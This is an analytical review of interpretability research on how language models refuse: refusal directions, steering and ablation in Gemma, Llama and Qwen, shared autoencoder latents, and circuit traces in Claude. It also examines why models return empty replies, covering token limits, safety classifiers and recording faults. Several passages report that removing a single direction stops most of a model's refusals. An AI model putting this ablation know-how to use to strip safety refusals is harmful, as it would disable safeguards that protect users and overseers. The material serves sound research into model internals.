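Joad and colleagues ran versions of those three tests on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six of their eleven categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests. Each direction is the difference between the centroids of 32 prompts that should draw a refusal and 32 benign ones.

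The eleventh category is called over-refusal, but its refusal examples seem to come from XSTest's unsafe prompts. A separate check in Gemma used harmless prompts that the model had refused. Their direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for refusals of harmful prompts. But the over-refusal directions from two data sources had a similarity of only 0.15, so over-refusals may have no stable direction of their own.

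Pairs of the eleven directions in Gemma typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with extremes of 0.92 (hate speech and crime) and −0.06 (incomplete requests and XSTest). The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and one for the rest. Noise explains little of the differences between categories, because directions from repeated samples of one category had average similarities above 0.95. However, some of those samples overlapped. The hate-speech prompts came from SorryBench, which has only 50 of them, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14 prompts.

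All the directions except XSTest's start from the same benign pool. Sharing a pool could by itself produce similarities of about 0.5, as with Maskey and colleagues' directions, so values of 0.4 to 0.6 are poor evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

Differences in topic could also explain why the directions are separate. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model label each prompt's subject, then grouped the labels into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, accounted for 12% of prompts, and politics and law appeared in all eleven categories. So no category consists of a single topic, but the proportions differ between categories and could still affect the directions.

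In a better test, Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and added it to Gemma's hidden states on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26. Three other rewrites produced rises of 4 to 7, small enough to be chance, and two produced slight falls. These changes are measured against Gemma without steering, so a comparison with the original direction would be needed to show what the rewriting changed. They conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

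### What adding a direction can show

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The unmodified model had refused half of each group. Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the benign ones when any of the eleven directions was added at full strength. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed how often Qwen refused.

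Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but the hypothetical model that checks each number would behave the same way. Adding enough to either number would make it refuse everything, even though the two numbers never interact.

Strong steering also hides differences between directions. If refusal depends on one direction, steering along another with a similarity of only 0.1 to it will still cause refusals when the steering is ten times as strong.

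Weaker steering is more informative. At 30% of full strength, over-refusal in Gemma was 38 to 40% for the four categories about abilities and missing information, and 56 to 82% for the others. The single-direction view could explain this difference if the four weaker directions are less closely aligned with the shared one.

At the weakest setting, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 50% to between 89 and 97%, but refusals of benign prompts fell from 50% to between 20 and 29%. This is odd, because steering towards refusal shouldn't reduce over-refusal. One possible reason is that half the test prompts were ones the model had got wrong, and it might have got many of them right on a second run without steering. Running the unmodified model again would show how much of the change came from steering.

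The wording of the refusals gives better evidence of a difference. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its own limits, even for harmful requests. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals said the request was unclear. If steering raised only a general tendency to refuse, the wording should depend on the prompt, not the direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

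### What removing a direction can show

Joad and colleagues also removed a direction computed from safety prompts, then tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it had refused before the removal. Gemma still refused 0 to 15% of the prompts in the safety-related categories, including XSTest, and 34 to 45% in the other four. Llama and Qwen refused 11 to 49% in those four, but these were prompts Gemma had refused, and the other models may not have refused all of them even before the removal.

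The researchers infer that the remaining refusals depend on additional components. But more than half of Gemma's refusals in the four non-safety categories stopped, so refusals in those categories also seem to have something in common with safety refusals.

An inaccurate direction could explain the survivors too. Suppose all refusals depend on one shared direction, and the researcher removes a different one whose cosine similarity with it is *c*. If the rest of the hidden state is at right angles to both, the share of the refusal signal that remains is

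1 − *c*².

With *c* = 0.6, removing the direction leaves 64% of the signal, but adding it is still 60% as effective as adding the right one.

Models may also have backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until something suppresses earlier refusal features. A refusal that survives the removal of one direction may therefore come from a component that played no part in the original refusal.

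The other half of the test is to remove a non-safety direction and see whether safety refusals survive. In Gemma they did, but removing each of the four non-safety directions also stopped fewer than 5% of the non-safety refusals. This can't count as evidence for separate mechanisms, because the removals didn't disable the kind of refusal they were supposed to disable.

The choice of prompts seems to matter more than their category. In Gemma, removing a direction derived from one set of prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign requests, stopped 1.8% of refusals. Removing a direction derived from a second WildGuardMix set of the same size, filtered by whether the recorded replies were refusals, stopped 76%. In Qwen, removing the XSTest direction alone stopped most refusals (74% in one table of the paper and 92% in another), so some directions derived from a single source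 transfer well.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from all eleven categories stopped 70 to 87% of refusals, which they take as a sign of a shared core. But the paper's appendix doesn't support the claim that the directions behind these figures were built from all eleven categories. The 87%, for Qwen, matches the result for the filtered WildGuardMix set, which has only one source. The figures for Gemma and Llama match the best result from five samples of short questions that the models had refused crisply. Directions from ordinary mixtures of the eleven categories stopped an average of 27 to 46% of refusals, depending on the model and the size of the mixture.

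Even a mixed direction that stopped every refusal wouldn't prove that the decision is shared. In the imaginary model that checks each number, removing the average of the two directions turns (12, 0) into (6, −6) and (0, 12) into (−6, 6), and the model answers both. The refusals that remained in Gemma are more informative, because its most effective direction stopped 97% of safety-related refusals but only 41% of the others.

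### Shared latents

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a long list. Joad and colleagues used autoencoders with 16,384 latents for Gemma and recorded which latents were active just before the reply. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered benign ones. A latent active on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second would score 0.7.

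Adding the directions of the ten top-scoring latents for any category made Gemma refuse more, while adding random latents had much weaker effects. A weighted sum of the top latents reproduced each category's refusal direction with an average similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. Different directions could therefore be different mixtures of the same latents.

Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 top-scoring latents for each category to measure the overlap. Between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. The researchers describe a core of shared latents and a tail of specific ones, which might explain why the directions have similar effects but produce different wording.

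Eleven random lists would share almost no latents, but ranking could produce an overlap even if the categories have no common core. Suppose only 200 latents distinguish refused from answered prompts in a category, and most of the others are never active and so score zero. The program must fill the other 800 places with latents tied at zero, and if it takes them in numerical order, it will pick many of the same ones for every category. The overlap was nearly identical at layers 9, 20 and 31, which would be surprising if it measured how refusal develops through the model. Joad and colleagues report no baseline for this overlap, but shuffling the labels and repeating the ranking would provide one.

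The labels for individual latents are also uncertain. GPT-4 generated them from the prompts that activated each latent most. It labelled latent 7137 as requests with missing input when given all the data, and as malware and doxxing requests when given only prompts about crime. The latent may respond to something both kinds of request have in common, or to several unrelated things.

Some sharing is also inevitable just before the reply, because refusals of every kind often begin with the same few words. It is therefore more useful to ask how early the mechanisms merge than whether they do.

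### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Looking at an earlier stage, Zhao and colleagues had found that prompts cluster by harmfulness at the end of the user's text and by refusal at the end of the template. To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so recognising harm should lead to "Certainly" and declining should lead to "No".

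For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Ordinary steering can't show this difference, because adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

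The comparison isn't quite even, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every token. The refusal direction had little effect otherwise. It might also simply promote negative replies such as "No". The main conclusion still holds, because promoting "No" is different from changing the model's judgment of a request.

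One step can also happen without the other in a model that isn't steered. For example, one model answered some harmful prompts even though they clustered with other harmful prompts. In another experiment, further training made a model comply with harmful requests, but its hidden states at the end of the user's text still represented those requests as harmful. The refusal direction was also still present after that training, however, so the change in behavior may have happened at a later step.

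Recognising harm and declining look more like successive steps, in which the first usually triggers the second, than two separate mechanisms for refusing. If so, a map made at the end of the user's text and one made at the end of the template would show different stages of the same process.

Representations of different kinds of harm seem to become more alike between these stages. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal directions averaged 0.89. The difference at the earlier stage affects behavior. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the category's own harmfulness direction from requests about hate, harassment and violence, Qwen2 judged all of them harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning made it judge only 32% of them harmless, though subtracting the one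 for adult content worked on all of them.

Joad and colleagues found similar results for harm. At the end of the template, their directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92. The case that different kinds of harm involve separate mechanisms is therefore weak, and the case for several mechanisms depends mostly on refusals unrelated to harm.

### Tracing refusals step by step

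Those other refusals include replies in which a model says it doesn't know. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in that replaces the model's feed-forward networks with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could then see which features activated or suppressed others, and test their findings by changing features in the original model.

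When a prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. The trace showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a sport, apparently at random.

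A map of refused prompts could not show why Claude refused them. Questions about unknown people might form a region, but Claude would be refusing them mainly because they all lacked something that would switch off its default refusal.

Claude refused harmful requests by a different route. It would write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not for using them together, which produces a toxic gas. In refusals of this kind, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which then activate refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were regularly influential. These fell into several weak clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal is more complicated than one linear yes-or-no decision.

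The traces support the view that Claude detects harm and missing knowledge separately. Many kinds of harm feed into general features, while missing knowledge takes a different route. The traces don't establish whether the two routes share a final decision, because the researchers didn't disable one and test the other. Claude's refusals of both kinds usually begin with "I", so the routes must meet by the first word.

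Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also doesn't explain how attention selects the information it moves between tokens. They had to change the "can't answer" circuit very strongly, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

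The features also depend on the text used to find them. When Lindsey and colleagues trained feature dictionaries only on pretraining data, they found very few refusal features. They suggest that models learn about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to refusal. A sparse autoencoder trained on unsuitable text could therefore miss a refusal mechanism entirely. Joad and colleagues' autoencoder may also not match their model, since it was made for Llama 3.1 and they name the model as Llama 3.

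### An experiment that could separate the views

Defenders of a single direction can accept nearly all of this by arguing that the regions show different reasons for refusing, that all of these reasons raise the same refusal score, and that some refusals survive because the removed direction was only roughly right. Defenders of several regions can point to Gemma, where even the most effective direction left 59% of non-safety refusals in place, and to Claude's separate route for missing knowledge. The evidence favours one main decision for harmful requests, but is compatible with either view for refusals due to missing knowledge or abilities.

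A test of the kind in the last row of the first table could decide between them. A researcher would take one direction for harm and one for missing knowledge from prompts matched by topic, such as those that Son and colleagues wrote. The researcher would add each direction separately to harmless, answerable requests, at a strength that makes the model refuse only 10% of them, and then add both at once.

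If adding either direction alone makes the model refuse 10% of the requests, and the two mechanisms are separate and independent, adding both should make it refuse about 19% (1 − 0.9²). If both directions raise the same score, the rate should be clearly higher, because many requests that were just short of the threshold should now cross it. The researcher would first have to remove any overlap between the directions, since otherwise adding one would partly add the other. Later layers could still mix them, so the researcher would also have to check that adding one doesn't raise the other's signal.

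Removing each direction in turn would complete the test if each removal stops most refusals of the matching kind and the researcher also checks for backups that activate only after a removal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports roughly this pattern in Gemma-2-9B. In the same model, however, most of Joad and colleagues' single-category directions did almost nothing when removed. Testing both sets of directions on the same prompts would show whether the disagreement comes from the directions or from the kinds of refusal.

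## Whether empty replies form a region of their own

Unlike a refusal, an empty reply contains no words whose computation a researcher can look for, and its cause may lie outside the model, in a safety filter or a limit the researcher set. Two empty replies can have nothing in common in the model's hidden states, so a researcher has to find out what produced each one before asking whether they form a region.

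### Four ways to get no text

A chat model ends a reply by producing an end-of-turn token, which users never see. If this token comes first, the reply is empty. The model selects it by the same process as any other first token, such as "Sorry".

In a narrow sense, prompts that make a model stop at once must form a region. A token's score is the product of the final hidden state h (after normalisation) and an output vector u stored for that token. At temperature zero, the model stops immediately if

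u(end)·h > u(j)·h

for every other token j. Each of these conditions is a flat boundary, so the hidden states that meet all of them form one connected region with flat sides. But the same is true of every token that can ever come first, including "Sorry" and "The". What matters is whether these prompts also come together in earlier layers, where the model might represent a reason for stopping.

Token limits cause empty replies in a different way. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count towards the limit on the reply's length. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and that a reply may reach the limit before any visible text appears. It recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

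Suppose one question takes 60 reasoning tokens and another takes 150. With a token limit of 100, the second gets an empty reply, and with a limit of 1,000 the model answers both. A map made at the lower limit might show a clear region of empty replies, containing the questions that need more reasoning. That region would disappear at the higher limit, even though the model and prompts were the same.

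A developer describes what was probably a case of this in *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The model, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to run, occasionally returned nothing and gave no error. The developer raised the token limit and asked for less reasoning at the same time, which helped. Each change leaves more room for visible text, but we can't tell which one mattered.

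A third cause is safety classifiers, which are programs that check requests and replies and can stop a reply. Anthropic lists them for most of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. In an example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier declines a request and the user's program receives a normal response with an empty list where the text should be. A classifier can also stop a reply partway through, and the example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains a fragment of text. One classifier can therefore produce both empty replies and cut-off ones.

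A classifier could also take the model's hidden states as input instead of the text. The prompts it blocks might then form a region in the space of hidden states, but the classifier would still determine that region's boundary.

The fourth cause is the layout of the conversation. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies of two or three tokens with no content, which typically follow a tool result. For example, Claude calls a calculator and the developer's program sends back the answer. If the program always adds a line of text after the answer, Claude tends to follow the pattern and end its turn there. Sending Claude's own finished reply back with nothing added can have the same effect. This can happen whatever the sum is about, so a map of topics would show no pattern in these empty replies.

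### Fields that identify the cause

The text of an empty reply doesn't help tell these causes apart, but the response that contains it includes other fields. The table combines the fields from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's guide, and OpenAI's reference for the response format. The first OpenAI entry is an inference from how the other fields work.

| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
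| Immediate end of turn, including a turn that ends early because of the layout | `stop_reason` is `end_turn`, with two or three output tokens | `status` is `completed`, with no text |
| Token limit spent on reasoning | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` | `status` is `incomplete`, the reason is `max_output_tokens`, and `reasoning_tokens` is close to the limit |
| Safety classifier or filter | `stop_reason` is `refusal`, and `stop_details` usually names a policy area | `status` is `incomplete`, and the reason is `content_filter` |
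| Failed request | An HTTP error code | An `error` object |

A researcher who saves these fields can separate most empty replies by cause. Rerunning the prompt is less useful, because Anthropic warns that a request its classifiers have declined will usually be declined again by the same model. If a prompt returns nothing every time, the cause could be a classifier, a low limit or a model that reliably stops immediately.

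The fields can't show whether a model ended its turn because of the prompt's layout or because of what the prompt asked. To find out, the researcher has to change the layout and keep the request the same. The fields can also fail to show that a classifier stopped the turn. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, such a turn can report `end_turn`, and `stop_details` can be missing.

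Developers can also set the interface to pass a declined request to another model automatically. With this fallback on, a map of Fable 5 could show a prompt as answered when the text came from Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone mapping a single model should turn the fallback off.

### Blank replies in published tests

Published counts of blank replies show why the cause matters. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, gave 17 models 236 questions each. Of the 4,012 replies, 41 were blank. In a second run, each model received 2,131 variants of the questions, about nine per question, and 860 of the 36,227 replies failed.

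| Model | Blank replies in the first run | Failures in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 47 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 6 | 29 |
| Ministral Reasoning | 0 | 757 |

The Ministral base model left 9% of its replies blank in the first run, on 22 questions. At that rate, about 199 replies should have failed in the second run, but none did. Unless the two runs counted failures differently, a fault in the first run's set-up probably caused the blanks. If so, a map of the 22 questions would show only which ones the fault happened to affect.

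Ministral Reasoning failed on more than a third of the variants, but its records contained token numbers without a readable answer. The model had produced something, but the text was either lost or never readable. Four of Gemma's six blanks in the first run came from responses that lacked the field where the benchmark expected the answer. Such recording faults are a fifth source of empty replies, caused by neither a classifier nor the model's choice of tokens.

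Fable 5's empty replies look more like a real region. Its failure rate was about the same in both runs, at 2.5% and 2.2%. Three questions failed in every wording, so something in their content probably triggered the failures. Those questions account for roughly 27 of its 47 failures if the variants were spread evenly. Fable's records also show three attempts for each blank in the first run.

A safety classifier would explain both this pattern and Fable 5's repeated empty replies in DistressBench. But *The LALA Benchmark* cautions that its records don't fully explain why the models failed to answer. The stop reason for each reply would show whether a classifier was responsible.

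What a model leaves out can depend on the format of a question as well as its content. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test that asks unanswerable questions about images, GPT-4o was the only model that produced no output for some questions. It did this for 39 questions when the prompt offered a choice of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the justification for its answer in 520 of 1,500 cases when the prompt offered no choices, but seldom did so when it offered them. The region a researcher maps for either model would therefore depend on which format the prompts used.

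Empty replies are therefore unlikely to form a single region. A useful map would label each cause separately and leave out replies lost to software faults.

### The claim that models fall silent on "the void"

Rayan Pal's unreviewed preprint *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* (2026) argues that some empty replies come from the models themselves and depend on the prompt's meaning. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both return nothing when told to embody concepts such as "the void". A system prompt told the model to be whatever concept the user named and to output only what that concept would express. The user then sent an instruction such as "Be the void."

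Pal ran each prompt 30 times at temperature zero. The main void concepts produced an empty reply in all 30 runs, while the control concepts normally produced text. GPT-5.2 returned one empty reply in 30 runs for the control "thunder". Pal claims that the effect doesn't depend on the token limit and partly persists despite attempts to break it. More concepts produced empty replies when the prompt explicitly permitted silence.

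If this is right, two companies' models share a region of prompts, defined by meaning, where the most likely first token ends the turn. That would be surprising, and the token limit is the obvious thing to check.

An informal replication, also unreviewed, found that the limit did matter. With the same system prompt, "Be the void." and no limit, the model used 153 reasoning tokens and then replied with ∅, the empty-set symbol. With a limit of 100, the model spent all 100 tokens on reasoning and the reply was empty. The limit fully explains this case, because no tokens were left for visible text.

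The replication is also weak evidence. It reports one result for each setting and doesn't name the model. It sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and the settings there may have differed from Pal's. The replication contradicts the claim that the limit doesn't matter, but only for the model it tested. Claude Opus 4.6 could still be ending its turn immediately, for instance if Pal ran it without hidden reasoning.

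Pal's earlier results make the token limit look more important. In *Textual Emergence and the Void*, Pal (2025) asked GPT-5.1 to predict how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would answer five questions about topics such as consciousness, with a limit of 400 tokens for the reasoning and reply together. Four of the five replies were empty, which Pal interprets as a sign that GPT-5.1 can't model Claude. The fifth had 807 characters, or about 200 tokens of English, so GPT-5.1 had finished its reasoning on that question within the other 200. It may have needed more than 400 tokens for each of the other four questions. Pal's instructions for repeating the test specify a limit of exactly 400 and warn that any change may affect the result.

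In a post from February 2026, under the name rayanpal_, Pal reported empty replies from several models at even lower limits. Gemini 3 Flash had a limit of two tokens and returned nothing for any prompt, including "Hello". Hidden reasoning could have used up both tokens, and a reluctance to speak about deep concepts can't explain an empty reply to "Hello". GPT-5.2 had a limit of 100 tokens. It answered factual questions but returned nothing for 18 words that Pal chose for their meaning. Factual questions may need less reasoning than a word given without explanation, so a token limit could produce this contrast.

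The same post reports that Claude Opus 4.5, limited to one token, returned nothing for 18 Chinese characters with abstract meanings. Opus 4.6 answered 13 of them. A one-token reply would also look empty if the token were a line break or one piece of a character that takes several tokens. The stop reason would then be `max_tokens`, whereas it would be `end_turn` if Claude had ended its reply without writing anything.

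To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the prompts at several token limits, from 100 to well above 25,000, and save the stop reason and number of reasoning tokens for each reply. If the limit is the cause, the stop reasons will show that the empty replies ran out of tokens, and these replies will disappear as the limit rises. If the models are stopping by themselves, the stop reason will be a normal ending at every limit. The controls would also need to be abstract words that require as much reasoning as "the void", since an easier word would get an answer at a limit where a harder one comes back empty.

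The temperature also needs to vary, because at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, even if its lead is small. If the end-of-turn token had a probability of 40% and no other token had more than 30%, all 30 of 30 runs would return an empty reply at temperature zero, but only about 12 would at temperature 1.

Even if the effect is confirmed, a map of null responses arguably shouldn't include these empty replies. The system prompt is a request for whatever the void would express, and an empty reply is a reasonable way to fulfil it. The preprint claims to separate its effect from ordinary instruction-following, but permission to be silent produced more empty replies, which suggests that following instructions plays some part.

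### How likely a model is to stop at once

Researchers can directly measure the probability that an open model stops immediately. This probability was surprisingly high in older translation models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the output that a translation model scored highest overall. For more than half the sentences in an English–German test set, that output was empty.

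This happens because the score of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and an empty output has only one token, the one that ends the text. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.002 to ending the translation immediately, and a good translation has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The good translation scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is half the score of the empty one. A program that picks the most probable token at each step would still not return the empty output, because the good translation's first token has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.002 for ending immediately.

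Chat models also pick one token at a time, so a reply is empty only if the first token picked is the end-of-turn token, either because it is the most likely or by chance. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), an informal and unreviewed test, measured how likely that is in two small Gemma models from Google. The 60 prompts were 20 ordinary questions, 20 requests for silence such as "Say nothing", and 20 edge cases such as an empty prompt. For 54 of them, the probability of stopping at once rounded to zero. The prompt "Your response should be empty" raised it to only 0.58%.

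Ten prompts written to produce an empty reply did little better. In Gemma 2, the best one raised the probability of an empty reply to 3.34%, and the model produced a line break instead. In Gemma 3, the probability stayed at about zero for all ten.

The test also checked whether the software prevents an immediate stop. A model's scores become probabilities through the exponential function, so adding 50 to the end-of-turn score multiplies the odds of stopping by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Gemma's probability of stopping immediately was around 10⁻¹⁰ without the boost, and with it Gemma stopped immediately. The software therefore allowed an immediate stop, but one was extremely improbable without the boost.

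In one measurement, Gemma 3 gave an immediate stop a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is compatible with what Stahlberg and Byrne found. A particular 100-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.8 has a slightly lower overall probability, 0.8¹⁰⁰, or 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The empty reply could be more probable than any particular long reply and still almost never appear, because so many different long replies are possible.

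A small amount of further training made the smaller Gemma model (Gemma 3, with one billion parameters) much more likely to return nothing when asked for silence. After five examples, each pairing a request for silence with an empty reply, the probability of an immediate stop on such requests was 86%. After ten, it was 99.7%. On 60 test prompts, a version trained on nine examples returned nothing for all 20 requests for silence and 18 of the edge cases, but still answered every ordinary question.

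This trained model's empty replies are the best documented so far, because their cause is known and the prompts share an obvious feature. But nobody has mapped the model's hidden states. The post also doesn't say whether any training examples closely resembled the test prompts. If some did, the spread to 38 prompts would be less impressive.

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* concludes that language models don't stop at once because their training never included an empty reply, and calls this "guaranteed". The measurements fit that explanation, but confirming it would require access to Gemma's training data. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model, since Anthropic documents that Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens with no content. If ten examples are enough to teach a model to return nothing for some kinds of prompt, a few accidental blanks in a company's training data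 could do the same. A region of real empty replies could then differ between versions of a model.

### Glitch tokens, where clusters led to a cause

Unusual positions on a map can lead researchers to the cause of odd behaviour. In 2023, researchers clustered the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Mapping the semantic void*, by Watkins, recounts that the same few strange tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", were nearest to the centres of many different clusters.

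These tokens weren't typical of all those clusters. They lay unusually close to the average of the whole vocabulary, which made them hubs.

GPT-J, several GPT-3 models and the newly released ChatGPT failed to repeat these strings when users asked them to. Researchers came to agree that this happened because the tokens were in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so training had barely adjusted their embeddings. These tokens became known as glitch tokens.

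Too little training also explains glitch tokens outside the original cluster. Several dozen glitch tokens eventually turned up, and some lay unusually far from the average, so being close to it wasn't the cause. An unusual distance in either direction was a symptom of too little training. Anyone with the training text can test this explanation by counting how often each token occurs.

Random starting points don't fully explain the tokens' positions. Independent random points in 4,096 dimensions would normally be far apart, yet the innermost tokens in GPT-J were as close as 0.06 to the average position, compared with about 1 for a typical token. Either the starting points were very close together, or something in training moved the neglected tokens together.

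Nobody has yet gone through the same steps for empty replies. A cluster of them on a map would be a reason to look for something the prompts share, and then to test whether it predicts empty replies outside the cluster. If a low token limit were the cause, for example, long arithmetic problems should also get empty replies, even though they would appear elsewhere on the map.

### Definitions from points without tokens

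Watkins then explored the parts of GPT-J's embedding space that contain no tokens, which he calls the "semantic void". Despite its name, the void is unrelated to Pal's empty replies. Watkins picked a random point at a chosen distance from the average embedding, gave GPT-J that point as if it were the embedding of a word, and asked for a typical definition of the word. He did this for 100 points at each of 112 distances.

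GPT-J's definitions were stock phrases that varied with distance from the average. At the average, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where nearly all real tokens lie, most definitions described people belonging to groups, power or states of being. Between about 2 and 200, definitions of small objects became common, often round, flat or yellowish-white ones, and the definitions were most varied at around 5 to 10. Beyond about 500, nearly every definition again described a person who belongs to a group.

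Watkins doesn't explain the pattern, and some of it comes from geometry alone. He first reported that the tokens lie where two shells intersect, one of radius about 2 around the origin and one of radius about 1 around their average. Commenters pointed out that a single round cloud of random points would look the same. The average is 1.718 from the origin, and in so many dimensions a random step away from it is almost at right angles to the line back to the origin. A step of length 1 therefore ends about √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99 from the origin. The tokens would also seem to form a shell around any other point they were measured from.

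Another objection concerns normalisation. Before each layer uses a vector, GPT-J rescales it to a standard size, so the layer responds mainly to the vector's direction. For a random point at distance *r* from the average, the angle between the point's direction and the average's is about

arctan(*r* / 1.718).

This gives an angle of 3 degrees at a distance of 0.1, 30 degrees at 1, 80 degrees at 10 and 89 degrees at 100. Watkins's distances therefore largely measure angle indirectly, and near the average the layers receive almost the same input whichever point he picks.

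The angle can't explain the whole pattern, because it changes by only one degree between distances of 100 and 10,000, yet the definitions became much less varied. The vector's length may matter over that range. If the vector is thousands of times longer than usual, what the layers add hardly changes it, and GPT-J can do little with the supposed word.

Watkins doubts that normalisation is the main cause, because he got a similar definition without altering any embedding. When he asked GPT-J to define an empty string in quotation marks, it answered "A person who is a member of a group." Later tests on fifteen other open models produced many of the same stock definitions. The models may default to these phrases whenever they are asked to define a word they have no information about.

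The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. At a distance of 0.1, a prompt that began "According to the dictionary" usually produced "to be" or "to become", with no mention of groups. Distance is not the only other factor. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, Watkins added random vectors to points he had already sampled, and the definitions drifted further from the originals as the added vectors grew. Always choosing the most probable token may account for some of the more specific phrases, since "member of the Church of" has few likely continuations. Sampling at temperature 1 would show how much of the pattern depends on that choice.

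The maps contain no region of empty replies. Watkins reports definitions from the average embedding out to points thousands of times further away than any token. The maps also can't show how GPT-J treats real requests, because no prompt made of ordinary tokens would give the model any of these points as input.
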